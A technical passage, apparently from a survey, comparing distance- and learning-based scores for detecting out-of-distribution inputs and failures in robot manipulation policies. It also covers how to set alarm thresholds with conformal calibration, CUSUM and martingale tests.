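The Mahalanobis distance still assumes that the training data form a single cloud that is densest in the middle. For example, if one feature has two training points, at −5 and +5, their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 5. A test point at 0 then has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, the lowest possible, while each training point has a distance of 1. The test point is therefore rated as more normal than the training data, even though it is 5 away from its nearest neighbour. This could happen if half of the demonstrations reach for the mug from the left and half from the right, and the arm hovers between the two.

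Nearest-neighbour distance needs no assumption about the shape of the data, only enough examples to cover the normal situations. Yiyou Sun and colleagues set out the version that most later work uses in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022). They scale all vectors to length one and take the distance to the k-th closest training vector:

s(z) = ‖ẑ − r̂₍ₖ₎‖, where ẑ = z/‖z‖.

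With k = 1, a single bad training frame, such as one with a hand over the lens, is enough to make similar frames look normal later. With a larger k, a frame looks normal only if several training frames resemble it. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022), which scores each location in an image separately, averages the distances to the k closest vectors instead. In robot recordings made at ten frames a second, the ten nearest neighbours may all come from the same second of one demonstration, so it would be sensible to count at most one neighbour per demonstration.

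After scaling, the squared distance between two vectors is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. The distance depends only on direction, so a dim image is no longer far from the training data just because it activates the whole network more weakly. But scaling can also destroy information. In the one-feature example, every positive number becomes +1, so a test point at 0.1 would be at distance zero from the training point at +5. With a thousand features, scaling loses much less information, but it still loses some.

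Lee's class-conditional Mahalanobis distance handles clusters by giving each class c its own mean μ_c. The score is the smallest of the distances √((z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c)), with one matrix S shared by all classes. A policy that outputs continuous motions has no classes, but a policy that picks from a fixed list of actions can treat each action as a class. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) did this for agents that play Atari games, in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They also gave each action its own covariance matrix, since they saw no reason why all actions should have the same spread. The drawback is that each matrix is then estimated from fewer samples.

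If the training data has no classes, k-means clustering can find groups in it. It places K centres so that the training vectors lie as close as possible to their nearest centre, and the score is the Euclidean distance from z to the nearest centre. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, tested a version called PCA-kmeans, which first projects the features onto their principal components (the directions in which they vary most) and then uses 64 centres. PCA-kmeans needs very little memory, but it treats all clusters as round and equally wide, and it can't detect a deviation along a direction that the projection dropped.

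### Subtracting the ordinary variation

Ren and colleagues proposed the relative Mahalanobis distance in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021), after finding that the plain version often fails on inputs that resemble the training classes. It fits one more Gaussian to all the training data together, ignoring the classes, and subtracts the squared distance to that Gaussian, D₀², from the squared distance to the nearest class:

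s(z) = min over c of D_c(z)² − D₀(z)².

Suppose that one feature separates mugs (mean +5) from bowls (mean −5), with a variance of 1 within each class, and that a second feature follows the brightness of the image, with mean 0 and a variance of 1. Over both classes together, the first feature has a variance of 26. A mug in very odd light, at (5, 4), and a new kind of object, at (1, 0), both have a squared distance of 16 from the mug mean. Under the overall Gaussian, the squared distance is about 17 for the mug and 0.04 for the new object. Subtracting these from 16 gives relative scores of about −1 and 16. The effect of the odd light cancels out, so the mug scores the same as a mug in normal light.

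This distance suits a classifier that should flag new objects and ignore changes in lighting, but it would be a poor choice for a robot whose grasp fails in the dark. It also requires two covariance matrices, and *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that it becomes less effective with many features, where correlations are hard to estimate.

### Training the features to suit the formula

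Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), which Lukas Ruff and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps the simplest formula and changes the features. It fixes a centre c and trains a network φ on normal inputs x₁, …, xₙ to minimise

(1/n) · (‖φ(x₁) − c‖² + … + ‖φ(xₙ) − c‖²),

plus weight decay. The score of a new input is ‖φ(x) − c‖². Training pulls the normal data into a tight ball, so the Euclidean distance becomes a reasonable measure.

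The objective can also cause complete feature collapse, because a network that outputs c for every input has zero error. The original method blocks the easiest ways to reach this solution by leaving out bias terms, avoiding activation functions with an upper or lower limit where a unit could get stuck, and choosing a c that the network can't produce just by setting its weights to zero. The engineer also has to train and run a second network, which loses the main advantage of using the policy's own features.

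The table compares the formulas for 1,024 features. It assumes 30,000 training frames, for example 100 demonstrations of 300 frames each, and ten classes for the formulas that use classes.

| Distance | What it assumes about the training features | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, to the mean | one round cloud | 1,024 |
| Mahalanobis | one elliptical cloud | 1.05 million |
| Class-conditional Mahalanobis | one ellipse per class, all the same shape | 1.06 million |
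| Relative Mahalanobis | the same, plus one ellipse around everything | 2.11 million |
| To the nearest of 64 centres | round clusters of similar width | 66,000 |
| Nearest neighbour | examples that cover all normal situations | 31 million |
| Deep SVDD | normal inputs that a network can pull into one ball | 1,024, plus the network |

Except for Deep SVDD, these methods compute a score with roughly one multiplication per stored number, so all of them are fast on a graphics card. Nearest-neighbour distance needs far more memory and computation when the monitor keeps image patches separate. With 256 patches per frame, the store grows to nearly 8 billion numbers and each new frame requires 256 searches, so the monitor would have to keep only a sample of the patches.

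### Why a covariance matrix needs so many samples

A covariance matrix for 1,024 features has 524,800 distinct entries, all of which must be estimated from the training vectors. Two training points in a plane vary only along the line that joins them, so the estimated variance across that line is zero, and any point off the line is infinitely far away. More generally, n vectors vary around their mean in at most n − 1 directions, so the matrix has no inverse if n is no larger than the number of features, d.

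With more samples than features, the inverse exists but is systematically wrong. The estimate makes the spread too small in some directions and too large in others, and dividing by a variance that is too small has the larger effect. The training vectors don't reveal the error, because the matrix was fitted to them: their average squared distance is exactly d, however few there are. For new vectors from the same Gaussian, the average is

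d(n + 1)/(n − d − 2).

With 2,000 features and 5,000 samples, the expected squared distance from the mean is 3,336 for ordinary new inputs, compared with 2,000 for the training data. Ordinary new inputs therefore lie about 58 from the mean, and the training data about 45.

Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, simulated this case, which corresponds to a ResNet-101 with 5,000 images per class. Outliers could be distinguished from ordinary test data only beyond a distance of about 62, or about 50 with 20,000 samples. In another simulation, with two clusters and 2,000 features, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance fell to about 0.5 when each cluster had 1,000 training points. This is expected because 2,000 points around two estimated means vary in at most 1,998 directions, fewer than the number of features.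 With 10,000 points per cluster, the AUROC came close to that of the local outlier factor, a score that compares a point's distance from its neighbours with their distances from their own neighbours. The local outlier factor had an AUROC above 0.8 with either number of points.

Estimation error also makes a chi-squared cut-off unreliable. If the features are Gaussian and S is exact, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, and Zhang and colleagues take their cut-off from it. For 2,000 features and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the cut-off is about 2,150. Ordinary new inputs in the example above average 3,336, so nearly all of them would raise an alarm. Zhang and colleagues avoid much of this problem by first reducing the features to a smaller number of principal components. Nearest-neighbour distance is less vulnerable to estimation error. *Latent space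 analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) takes the cut-off from the k-th-neighbour distances among the reference vectors, which works as long as no vector counts as its own neighbour.

Regularisation adds a constant λ to every variance, replacing S with S + λI. In the earlier example, the features have variances 4 and 0.25. If a small sample gives an estimate of 0.01 for the second variance, an ordinary point at (0, 0.5), one true standard deviation from the mean, scores 5. With λ = 0.25, it scores 0.98, while (4, 0) barely changes, from 2 to 1.94. The constant has the most effect where the estimated variance is smallest, which is also where errors in the estimate distort the score most. If λ is too large, the score approaches a rescaled Euclidean distance. At λ = 100, (4, 0) again scores higher than (0, 2). The Ledoit–Wolf method blends S with a multiple of the identity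 matrix, using the data to estimate which proportion will give the smallest error.

Other remedies are to share one matrix among classes or to keep only its diagonal. Maciejewski and colleagues compared these on real image networks and found that no method was best on every benchmark. On some, the plain or standardised Euclidean distance did best. They also tested a robust estimator, which fits the matrix to the most compact subset of the data so that corrupted samples have little influence. With many features, it widened the gap between training and test distances. Zhang's group found a robust estimator useful when some of the data were corrupted, but they applied it after reducing the number of features.

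Consecutive robot frames are nearly copies of each other, so a dataset has fewer independent samples than frames. By the formula above, 30,000 independent frames would be ample for 1,024 features, and new frames would average only 3.5% above the training frames in squared distance. If only one frame in twenty adds anything new, the estimate behaves roughly as if it came from 1,500 samples, and ordinary new frames average more than three times the squared distance of the training frames. Scoring held-back rollouts will expose this gap, which scoring only the training frames would miss.

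### Feature length and Mahalanobis++

The class-conditional distance assumes that each class is Gaussian and that all classes have the same covariance, and more data won't help if the features aren't Gaussian. Müller and Hein checked both assumptions on SwinV2-B, an image network that classifies ImageNet with 87.1% accuracy but detects OOD inputs poorly with this distance. In a Gaussian with 1,024 features, nearly all vectors have about the same length, because the squared length is a sum of many terms whose fluctuations mostly cancel. The variation in length described in the first section, both between and within classes, therefore violates the assumptions.

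The shared covariance matrix gives wrong scores when the variance differs between classes. Suppose that, in some direction, the features of class A have a variance of 9 and those of class B have a variance of 1. If the classes are equally common, the shared variance is 5. Now suppose an unfamiliar image with a short feature vector lies 3 units from B's mean in that direction. This is 3 of B's standard deviations, but the image's score is only 3/√5, or about 1.3. An ordinary member of A that lies one standard deviation from A's mean gets the same score.

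Mahalanobis++, the rescaled version from the benchmark table in the first section, divides every vector by its length before estimating the means and the matrix. For SwinV2-B, this roughly halved a measure of how much the classes' variances differ from the shared one, from 0.26 to 0.12. On NINCO, a set of OOD photographs checked to contain no ImageNet classes, the share of images that the detector missed fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. False alarms, the ordinary images that the detector rejected, were spread over 728 of the 1,000 classes, up from 634. For one vision transformer whose vector lengths were already well-behaved, the variance measure stayed at 0.05 and the average error over five OOD sets rose slightly, from 25.7% to 28.3%. Rescaling also helped the relative distance, though less. Its average error over all 44 networks fell from 41.8% to 38.9%, which is still worse than that of Mahalanobis++.

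These networks are all image classifiers, so it is unclear how well the correction works for robot policies. If a policy's last layer is linear, the length of the feature vector affects the size of the output, so rescaling might discard useful information. An engineer can check how much the lengths vary in the training data. If they hardly vary, rescaling will make little difference.

### A full case: the distance in VLA-FAIL

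VLA-FAIL applies the Mahalanobis distance, without classes or rescaling, to 1,024 last-layer features of a fine-tuned VLA. Most of the method adapts this distance to policies that start from random noise and plan many actions at once.

X-VLA and π₀.₅ generate motions by flow matching. The policy draws random noise a₀ and moves it in small steps along a velocity v(o, aₜ, t), which the network predicts from the observation o, the current noisy action aₜ and a time t that runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (the finished motion). Because the features depend on aₜ and t as well as on o, Seligmann and colleagues compute them all from one fixed noise sample at t = 0, both for the training data and on the running robot.

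The choice of t = 0 matters because the noise at the start has the same distribution whatever the camera shows, so a fixed sample is normal for every observation. Later, the partly formed motion depends on the scene. A fixed, half-formed reach to the left would be unusual when the mug is on the right, and this mismatch alone would disturb the features.

Computing the features at t = 0 takes one extra pass through the network, which can run in parallel with generating the motion. Starting every motion from the fixed sample would make the extra pass unnecessary, but the policy would then always generate the same motion for the same observation, even when several are equally good.

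The policies plan 20 actions (π₀.₅) or 30 (X-VLA), with one token per action. For each position s in the plan, the monitor stores a mean μₛ and a covariance matrix Sₛ, which it computes from the fine-tuning data. Its score is the largest squared distance over all positions:

score(o) = max over s of (fₛ(o) − μₛ)ᵀ (Sₛ + λI)⁻¹ (fₛ(o) − μₛ).

Taking the maximum keeps averaging from hiding a single strange position, as happened with the drinking glass when a monitor averaged over image patches.

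The regularisation constant λ is 10⁻⁶. The team includes it only to ensure the inverse exists and reports that it needs no tuning. A constant this small does little to correct a poor covariance estimate. For example, if the demonstrations never varied in some direction, a deviation of 0.01 in that direction adds 100 to the squared distance. With 100 demonstrations per task, a larger constant or Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage might be worth trying.

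The ablation in the previous section showed that separate statistics for each position detect failures better than shared ones. They also lead to earlier alarms, as measured by a score that combines precision with how far into the attempt the alarm comes. A missed failure counts as an alarm at the end of the attempt. Lower scores are better, and separate statistics reduced the score from 0.24 to 0.19 for X-VLA on a task with a drawer.

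It is a little odd that separate statistics for each position help, since the same linear layer turns the features at every position into an action. The team attributes this to values left in the features by earlier layers, which differ by position and which the last layer has learned to discard. An action consists of only a handful of numbers, so most directions in feature space have no effect on it, just as most have no effect on an image classifier's logits. The distance can therefore rise without any change in the planned motion.

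For a task of stacking two T-shaped blocks, extracting the features took 60 minutes for π₀.₅ and 67 minutes for X-VLA. Computing the means and matrices took another 3 minutes. While the robot runs, VLA-FAIL adds a few milliseconds per decision, or about 1 to 2%. That delay is for a powerful desktop graphics card (an RTX 5090) that ran the extra pass in parallel, so it would probably be larger on a mobile robot with a small processor. The method also requires the fine-tuning data, which someone who downloads a finished policy may not have.

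### Random network distillation

Two recent robot monitors replace the distance formula with a small trained network. Römer and colleagues' FIPER, discussed in the previous section, uses random network distillation. This technique comes from reinforcement learning, where it encourages agents to explore new situations. Two networks receive the policy's features z. The target network g has fixed random weights, and the predictor network p learns to reproduce g's output on successful rollouts. The score is the remaining error, ‖p(z) − g(z)‖².

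The predictor is trained to match the target, g, only at the training points. If those are −5 and +5, it learns g(−5) and g(5) but not g(0). Since g is an arbitrary function, the predictor's output at 0 will usually differ from g(0), which gives 0 a high score. A single number could match by chance, so both networks output many numbers, which are unlikely to all match.

FIPER's predictor has six layers and its target has four, so that the predictor is flexible enough to match the target on familiar data. The rate at which the error grows with distance from the data depends on the two networks and their random starting weights, and a point twice as far away won't necessarily score higher. The monitor stores two small networks instead of the training vectors, and each score takes one pass through both.

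FAIL-Detect, a monitor by Xu and colleagues, uses a variant that takes both the observation and the planned action as input. This variant can therefore flag a familiar scene that leads to an unusual motion, which a distance computed only from the observation would miss.

### Flow-based density

FAIL-Detect's main score, logpZO, comes from a network trained with flow matching to map data to noise, the reverse of what a flow-matching policy does. The network learns a velocity field that carries the observation features of successful demonstrations to standard Gaussian noise. For a new observation with features z, the monitor starts at z and follows the field from time 0 to time 1 to get a noise vector Z. The score is ‖Z‖². If the observation is familiar, Z should look like a typical Gaussian sample. Otherwise, Z may be far from the origin, where the Gaussian density, proportional to exp(−‖Z‖²/2),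 is low.

Distance in a learned flow's latent space is closely related to the Mahalanobis distance. If the training features were Gaussian with mean μ and covariance S, the linear map Z = S^(−1/2)(z − μ) would turn them into standard Gaussian noise, and ‖Z‖² would be the squared Mahalanobis distance. A learned flow can also be nonlinear, so it can handle a curved cloud of features that no ellipse fits.

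logpZO can miss points that fall in gaps between clusters of training data. Suppose the training points are tightly clustered around −5 and +5 in one dimension. A perfectly trained flow has to send the left cluster to the negative half of the Gaussian and the right cluster to the positive half. By symmetry, the point 0 goes to Z = 0 and gets the lowest possible score, just as with the single Gaussian. A full density calculation would catch this point because it adds a term for how much the flow compresses or stretches space, and the flow compresses the empty gap enormously. Xu's group also tested that version, called lopO. They expected logpZO to work better because the extra term is hard to estimate when there are many features, and logpZO was more consistent in their experiments. A real flow is imperfect and has many dimensions, so logpZO may still flag points in a gap, but its formula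 doesn't guarantee it.

Following the flow takes several passes through the network. Xu and colleagues measured 0.033 to 0.040 seconds per step on an A6000 graphics card, which is much slower than a matrix multiplication.

### How the scores compare on the same features

Seligmann and colleagues computed both learned scores from the same fixed-noise features as their Mahalanobis distance and tested all three on six real tasks. The table shows the averages. Higher is better for the precision-recall area, and lower is better for the detection-time figure introduced above.

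| Score | Precision-recall area, X-VLA | Precision-recall area, π₀.₅ | Detection time, X-VLA | Detection time, π₀.₅ | Preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 70 min |
| Random network distillation | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 153 min |
| logpZO | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 183 min |

The scores tie on average, and the team recommends the Mahalanobis distance because it is simpler and needs no training. On individual tasks, however, logpZO differed greatly from the Mahalanobis distance. With π₀.₅, its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.88 on a block-stacking task, where the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.73, and 0.61 on the mixer task, where the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.77. Random network distillation stayed closer to the Mahalanobis distance on most tasks. The comparison slightly favours the team's own method, since they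 used published settings for the learned scores and changed only the input size. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the score, because each method combined positions differently. Random network distillation averaged over the plan, logpZO modelled all positions jointly, and only the Mahalanobis distance took the maximum.

Park and colleagues, who ran the layer-by-layer test on OpenVLA, also compared five of these scores as failure detectors on ten simulated household tasks. Nearest-neighbour distance, which Seligmann's group didn't test, did best. Computed on feature directions, it had a balanced accuracy of 0.76 on the tasks that supplied the reference data, compared with 0.67 for the Mahalanobis distance, 0.66 for logpZO and 0.53 for both PCA-kmeans and random network distillation. On held-out tasks, nearest-neighbour distance fell to 0.64 and the others to between 0.49 and 0.55, close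 to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The rankings may differ because Park's test used a single detector for several tasks, whereas VLA-FAIL fits its statistics to one task at a time. Features from several tasks are likely to form separate clusters, and points in the gaps between them then score as normal under a single Gaussian. The Mahalanobis distance is a sensible starting point for a policy that does one task, but if the policy does many, it makes sense to fit separate statistics for each task or to use nearest neighbours.

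## Setting the alarm threshold on a stream of observations

A robot compares its monitor's score with the threshold many times a second, so a false-alarm rate that sounds low for a single image can produce an intolerable number of false alarms over an hour of work.

### What a per-frame rate means over an hour

Suppose the engineer sets the kitchen arm's threshold so that 1% of ordinary frames exceed it. At ten frames a second, the camera produces 36,000 frames an hour, and the monitor flags about 360 of them. If the 300 frames in a 30-second rollout were independent, the chance that none would be flagged is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so about 95% of good rollouts would contain at least one alarm.

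Consecutive frames look alike, so flagged frames tend to come in runs. The total is still 360 an hour, but fewer rollouts are affected. If each run lasts 20 frames, there are 18 runs among the hour's 120 rollouts, and about 15% of rollouts contain one. If a rollout's frames are either all flagged or all unflagged, only 1% of rollouts are affected. It is therefore hard to predict from the per-frame rate alone how often the robot will interrupt its owner.

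Dividing the 5% equally among the 300 frames, so that each has a false alarm rate of 1 in 6,000, keeps false alarms below 5% of rollouts however correlated the frames are. But the threshold for this rate is very hard to estimate. Fifty calibration rollouts contain 15,000 frames, of which only two or three would lie above it, quite possibly all from the same rollout.

### An accurate probe with frequent warnings

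Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested a score that ranks observations very well but gives frequent warnings when a threshold is applied at each step. The score comes from a logistic probe rather than a distance. The probe is a linear classifier that they trained on OpenVLA's internal activations to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. They ran a frozen copy of OpenVLA on five simulated household tasks, with 20 episodes (rollouts) of each task, or 100 episodes, per condition.

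Covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut the success rate from 57% to 17%. Within the failed episodes, the probe on layer 16 separated the last 15 steps before failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. Probes on layers 8 and 10 scored 0.952 and 0.801. A baseline that measured how much the policy's actions varied when the image was slightly jittered scored 0.496, no better than guessing. The area under the probe's precision-recall curve was only 0.352 because steps just before a failure are rare.

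Mahato and Ren set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the step scores from clean episodes, which had unaltered images. A warning started after two consecutive steps above the threshold, lasted three steps and was followed by a five-step pause. Even so, the six combinations of layer and monitor they tried gave between 3.32 and 6.05 warnings per clean episode, with the layer-16 probe giving the fewest.

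The threshold rule explains most of the warnings in clean episodes. Warnings were active for 2.63% of clean steps, which implies episodes of about 380 steps if each warning lasted three steps. With the threshold set at the 95th percentile, 5% of clean steps, about 19 per episode, exceed it however good the score is. Some of the warnings may have been justified, since 43 of the 100 ordinary clean episodes failed. But if the same share of these episodes failed, the steps just before failures would account for only about 7 of the 19. The warnings were still informative, since occluded episodes averaged 10.02 warnings, about three times as many as clean episodes.

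The probe was much weaker on jittered camera images, which it hadn't been trained on, with an AUROC of 0.689. A shift in colour caused no failures in 100 episodes, so the AUROC was undefined.

Even the 0.972 is probably optimistic for new episodes. The fitting and evaluation episodes shared their tasks, starting states and random seed, so the score may partly reflect the similarity between the two sets. Mahato and Ren also fitted the probe to the last 20 steps before failure but evaluated it on the last 15, and took the failure times from automatic rules that nobody had checked by hand. They describe the result as retrospective separability, not prediction. The warning counts have a similar limitation because they come from the same episodes that set the threshold.

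### Calibrating on whole rollouts

If the owner wants few interrupted rollouts, the engineer should calibrate on rollouts. The procedure is to hold back some successful rollouts, record the highest score that each one reaches, and set the threshold from these maxima. This is a form of conformal prediction. For M calibration rollouts and a target false-alarm rate δ, Römer and colleagues give the exact rule: sort the maxima and take the one at position

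⌈(M + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

from the bottom, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 rollouts and a 5% target, 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, so the threshold is the 49th smallest maximum, or the second highest.

If nothing distinguishes a new successful rollout from the original 50, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it is the largest or second largest, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%. With the 48th smallest maximum as the threshold, the probability would be 3/51, or 5.9%, which is over the target.

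Some robot monitors use the ordinary quantile of the calibration data without adding one to M. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) does this and therefore calls its error level approximate. The correction hardly matters with hundreds of rollouts but can matter a lot with ten. For a 10% target, the ordinary quantile of ten maxima is the 9th smallest, which gives a false-alarm rate of 2/11, or 18%.

With ten rollouts, no finite threshold can guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/11, or about 9%, because a new rollout has that chance of scoring higher than all ten. A 5% target needs at least 19 rollouts and a 1% target at least 99. Römer and colleagues averaged their results over targets from 1% to 10%, but they had only ten rollouts for each real task, so the exact rule can meet only the 10% target on those tasks.

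### Constant and time-varying thresholds

A single threshold for the whole rollout is simple, but normal scores often change during a task. Suppose the kitchen arm's scores stay near 2 while it reaches for the mug and rise to 5 when the gripper closes and blocks part of the view. A constant threshold of 6 suits the grasp, but a score of 4 during the reach would not raise an alarm, even though it would be very unusual.

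A conformal band sets a separate threshold for each step of the task. The engineer splits the calibration rollouts into two groups and uses the first to compute the mean score μ(t) at each step t. For each rollout in the second group, the engineer divides the score's excess over μ(t) by a scale s(t) at every step and keeps the largest result. The scale can be larger at steps where normal scores vary more. The threshold is then μ(t) + k·s(t), where k is the conformal quantile of these largest values. Each rollout still contributes a single number, so the guarantee holds for the whole rollout. *SAFE* (2025), a failure detector trained on VLA features, uses such a band and counts a successful rollout as falsely flagged if its score leaves the band at any time.

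The band requires more data, because rollouts in the first group can't also be used to set k. In the towel-folding experiments of Xu and colleagues, 7 rollouts from the normal condition were used for the mean and 23 for the width. A band also compares each step of a new rollout with the same step of the old ones. If the arm pauses for two seconds and then grasps the mug normally, the grasp's high scores arrive 20 steps late and may cross a threshold meant for a later part of the task.

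Another time-varying threshold takes a separate quantile at every step. It is tighter, but it has the per-frame problem again, since each of 300 steps can raise a false alarm. Römer and colleagues compared all three thresholds in FIPER. Their method raises an alarm only when both its novelty score and the uncertainty of the planned actions exceed their thresholds. The figures are averages over five tasks, with detection time as a fraction of the longest allowed rollout.

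| Threshold | Guarantee for whole rollouts | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | yes | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Conformal band | yes | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Separate quantile at each step | no | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |

The band caught more failures than the constant threshold, with only slightly more false alarms. The per-step quantile caught the most failures and caught them earlier, but it also flagged about a third of successful runs. It scored highest on the team's own measure, which combines accuracy and earliness. The per-step quantile may be the right choice where a missed failure could injure someone, but its frequent false alarms would be annoying in a kitchen robot.

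Even the two thresholds with a guarantee flagged a larger share of successful rollouts than the 1% to 10% the team had targeted. This is probably mainly because most test rollouts took place in altered conditions, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

Xu and colleagues tried both types of threshold on STAC, a score that measures how much the policy's successive plans disagree. Detection was earlier with a band than with a constant threshold in all eight simulated settings. In one, the average detection time fell from 352 steps to 119, while a successful attempt took 151. The band also improved weighted accuracy in five settings, but reduced it from 0.72 to 0.46 in another. The original STAC adds up disagreement over the whole rollout, so its late alarms are partly due to the score, not just the constant threshold.

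None of these methods determines the right target rate. In another test by Xu's group, raising the target from 1% to 20% increased weighted accuracy from 0.62 to 0.76 on one task and reduced it from 0.90 to 0.79 on another. *Foresight* (2026) chooses the target that gives the best balanced accuracy in cross-validation. This is a reasonable way to tune a detector when failure data are available, but the target then no longer reflects how many false alarms the owner will accept.

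### What the guarantee covers and when it lapses

If the calibration rollouts and a new successful rollout are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, then the probability that the new rollout's score ever exceeds the threshold is at most δ. This bound limits the share of successful rollouts that raise an alarm. It doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch any failures, since a monitor that never raises an alarm also satisfies it.

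The probability is also an average over possible calibration sets. An engineer has only one set, and the second-highest of its 50 maxima may happen to be low. For independent rollouts with continuous scores, the resulting threshold has a 28% chance of an actual false-alarm rate above 5%, and about a 3% chance of one above 10%. More calibration rollouts narrow this spread. Because the bound applies to each rollout separately, an arm that completes 120 successful rollouts an hour would still average between four and five false alarms in that time at a rate of 3.9%.

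Frames within a rollout are not exchangeable, because shuffling them would destroy the order that makes neighbouring frames similar. Ward and colleagues point out that whole rollouts can still be exchangeable, which is the main argument for taking one maximum per rollout. Collecting the rollouts still requires some care. Fifty rollouts from one sunny afternoon share the same light and camera position, so they are a poor sample of what the robot will see on later evenings.

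A change in the mix of tasks breaks the guarantee even if every task looks the same as before. Suppose 90% of the calibration rollouts move mugs and 10% move wine glasses, and the common threshold flags 2% of successful mug rollouts and 22% of successful glass rollouts. The overall false-alarm rate is 4%. If the arm starts moving mugs and glasses equally often, the rate rises to 12%. A separate threshold for each task avoids this if each task has enough calibration rollouts. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets thresholds this way, using the 0.9 quantile of the rollout maxima for each task.

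Retraining the policy makes an old threshold obsolete. If the monitor uses the policy's own features, the new weights change all of them, so a distance of 6 after retraining is not comparable to a distance of 6 before it. The engineer has to recompute the stored training features and collect new calibration rollouts. Features from a frozen general encoder keep their scale, but the retrained policy may move the arm toward the mug from another side and produce different images, which also requires new calibration.

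Calibration rollouts should also be separate from the data used to build the score. Römer and colleagues note that their proof requires this, although they used the same rollouts for both because it worked well in their experiments. If the same rollouts were used for both with nearest-neighbour distance, each calibration frame would be its own nearest neighbour and score zero. The threshold would then be zero, and every new rollout would raise an alarm.

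According to Ward and colleagues, the guarantee also lapses when the surroundings or operators change, hardware wears or sensors drift. A monitor should react to at least some of these changes, but in Xu and colleagues' tests on real robots, bands calibrated in normal conditions sometimes flagged every rollout in an altered setting, including the successful ones. Bands calibrated on successes from the altered setting generally worked better, but someone has to collect those successes first. The team suggests that some of the successful rollouts deserved to be flagged because the robot had moved slowly or jerkily.

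### Adding up evidence over time

Thirty slightly strange frames in a row are stronger evidence of a shift than a single strange frame, which may be a reflection. The simplest way to account for this is to average the score over recent frames. Ward and colleagues use a window of 50 samples that gives the latest ones the most weight, then take the maximum of the smoothed score for each rollout. The conformal guarantee still applies because the smoothing is part of the score.

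Averaging ten independent frames reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 32% of its original size, but if every pair of frames has a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 74%. Smoothing therefore helps less on video, where nearby frames are correlated, and it also delays the alarm. Römer and colleagues compared a sliding window with using only the current step and with adding up the score since the start of the rollout. Using only the current step flagged most successful rollouts, and the window greatly reduced these false alarms with a small delay. Adding up the score made detection much slower and worked mainly because failed rollouts last longer.

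A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, has no fixed window. It keeps a running total

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − a),

where xₜ is the current score and a is an allowance somewhat above the normal average. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit b, and usually resets S to zero afterwards. Suppose the kitchen arm's normal scores average 3.5, a is 4.5 and b is 5. A single frame with a score of 9 adds 4.5, which isn't enough for an alarm, and an average frame then takes 1 away. But if the score settles at 5, each frame adds 0.5, and the alarm comes at the eleventh frame. A per-frame threshold of 6 would never detect that change. A sum also grows during any long stretch of harmless but correlated high scores, so a and b need calibration on real rollouts too.

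Martingale tests accumulate evidence through betting. A gambler starts with 1 and bets against the claim that nothing has changed, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If it is true, the gambler's money is a martingale, which means its expected value after the next bet equals its present value. Provided the money can't go negative, the probability that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%. A monitor that raises an alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm, however long it runs. If the claim is false, a good betting strategy makes the money grow exponentially.

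A bet for a distance monitor usually starts from a p-value, the share of calibration scores at least as high as the new one. One simple strategy multiplies the money by 0.5/√p. An unusual observation with p = 0.01 multiplies it by 5, and an ordinary one with p = 1 halves it. If the p-values are uniform between 0 and 1, as they should be when the distribution hasn't changed, the average factor is 1.

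Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, applied such bets to a Deep SVDD distance in a simulated emergency-braking system. A network trained with little or no rain estimated the distance to a stopped car from camera images. In one test the rain grew heavier, the estimate was wrong by almost 9 metres, and the cars collided. The monitor combined the p-values from a sliding window of ten frames. They chose ten because the correlation between scores fell below 0.1 for frames more than nine apart (about half a second). Across 200 simulated drives, the average delay was under one second, with very few false alarms. But they had searched for settings that would give a short delay and fewer than two false alarms, apparently on the same drives. Frames within the window were still correlated, so the bets weren't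 fair and the 1% bound didn't apply.

### Testing for a change across episodes

Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, deal with correlation between observations by using only one sample per episode. They keep a set of old samples that no classifier has trained on. After each new episode, they pair its sample with one of these and have a small neural network guess which is newer. If the distribution hasn't changed, no classifier can do better than chance. They then add the new sample to the network's training data, so the network can learn to recognise new kinds of change.

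After n episodes with S right guesses, the evidence is

Mₙ = eˢ / ((1 + e)/2)ⁿ.

A right guess multiplies the evidence by e/1.859, or 1.46, and a wrong guess multiplies it by 1/1.859, or 0.54. These factors average to 1, as a fair bet requires. Twelve right guesses in a row bring the evidence to about 95, and a thirteenth takes it past the alarm level of 100. If the network is right 80% of the time, the evidence takes about 26 episodes to reach that level.

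These stakes are too high to detect a subtle change. The logarithm of the evidence grows on average by p − 0.62 per episode, where p is the share of right guesses. A network that is right 60% of the time has found a real difference, but its evidence shrinks and the alarm will probably never sound. Smaller stakes, such as factors of 1.20 and 0.80, would detect this change after about 230 episodes but would take longer to detect a large one.

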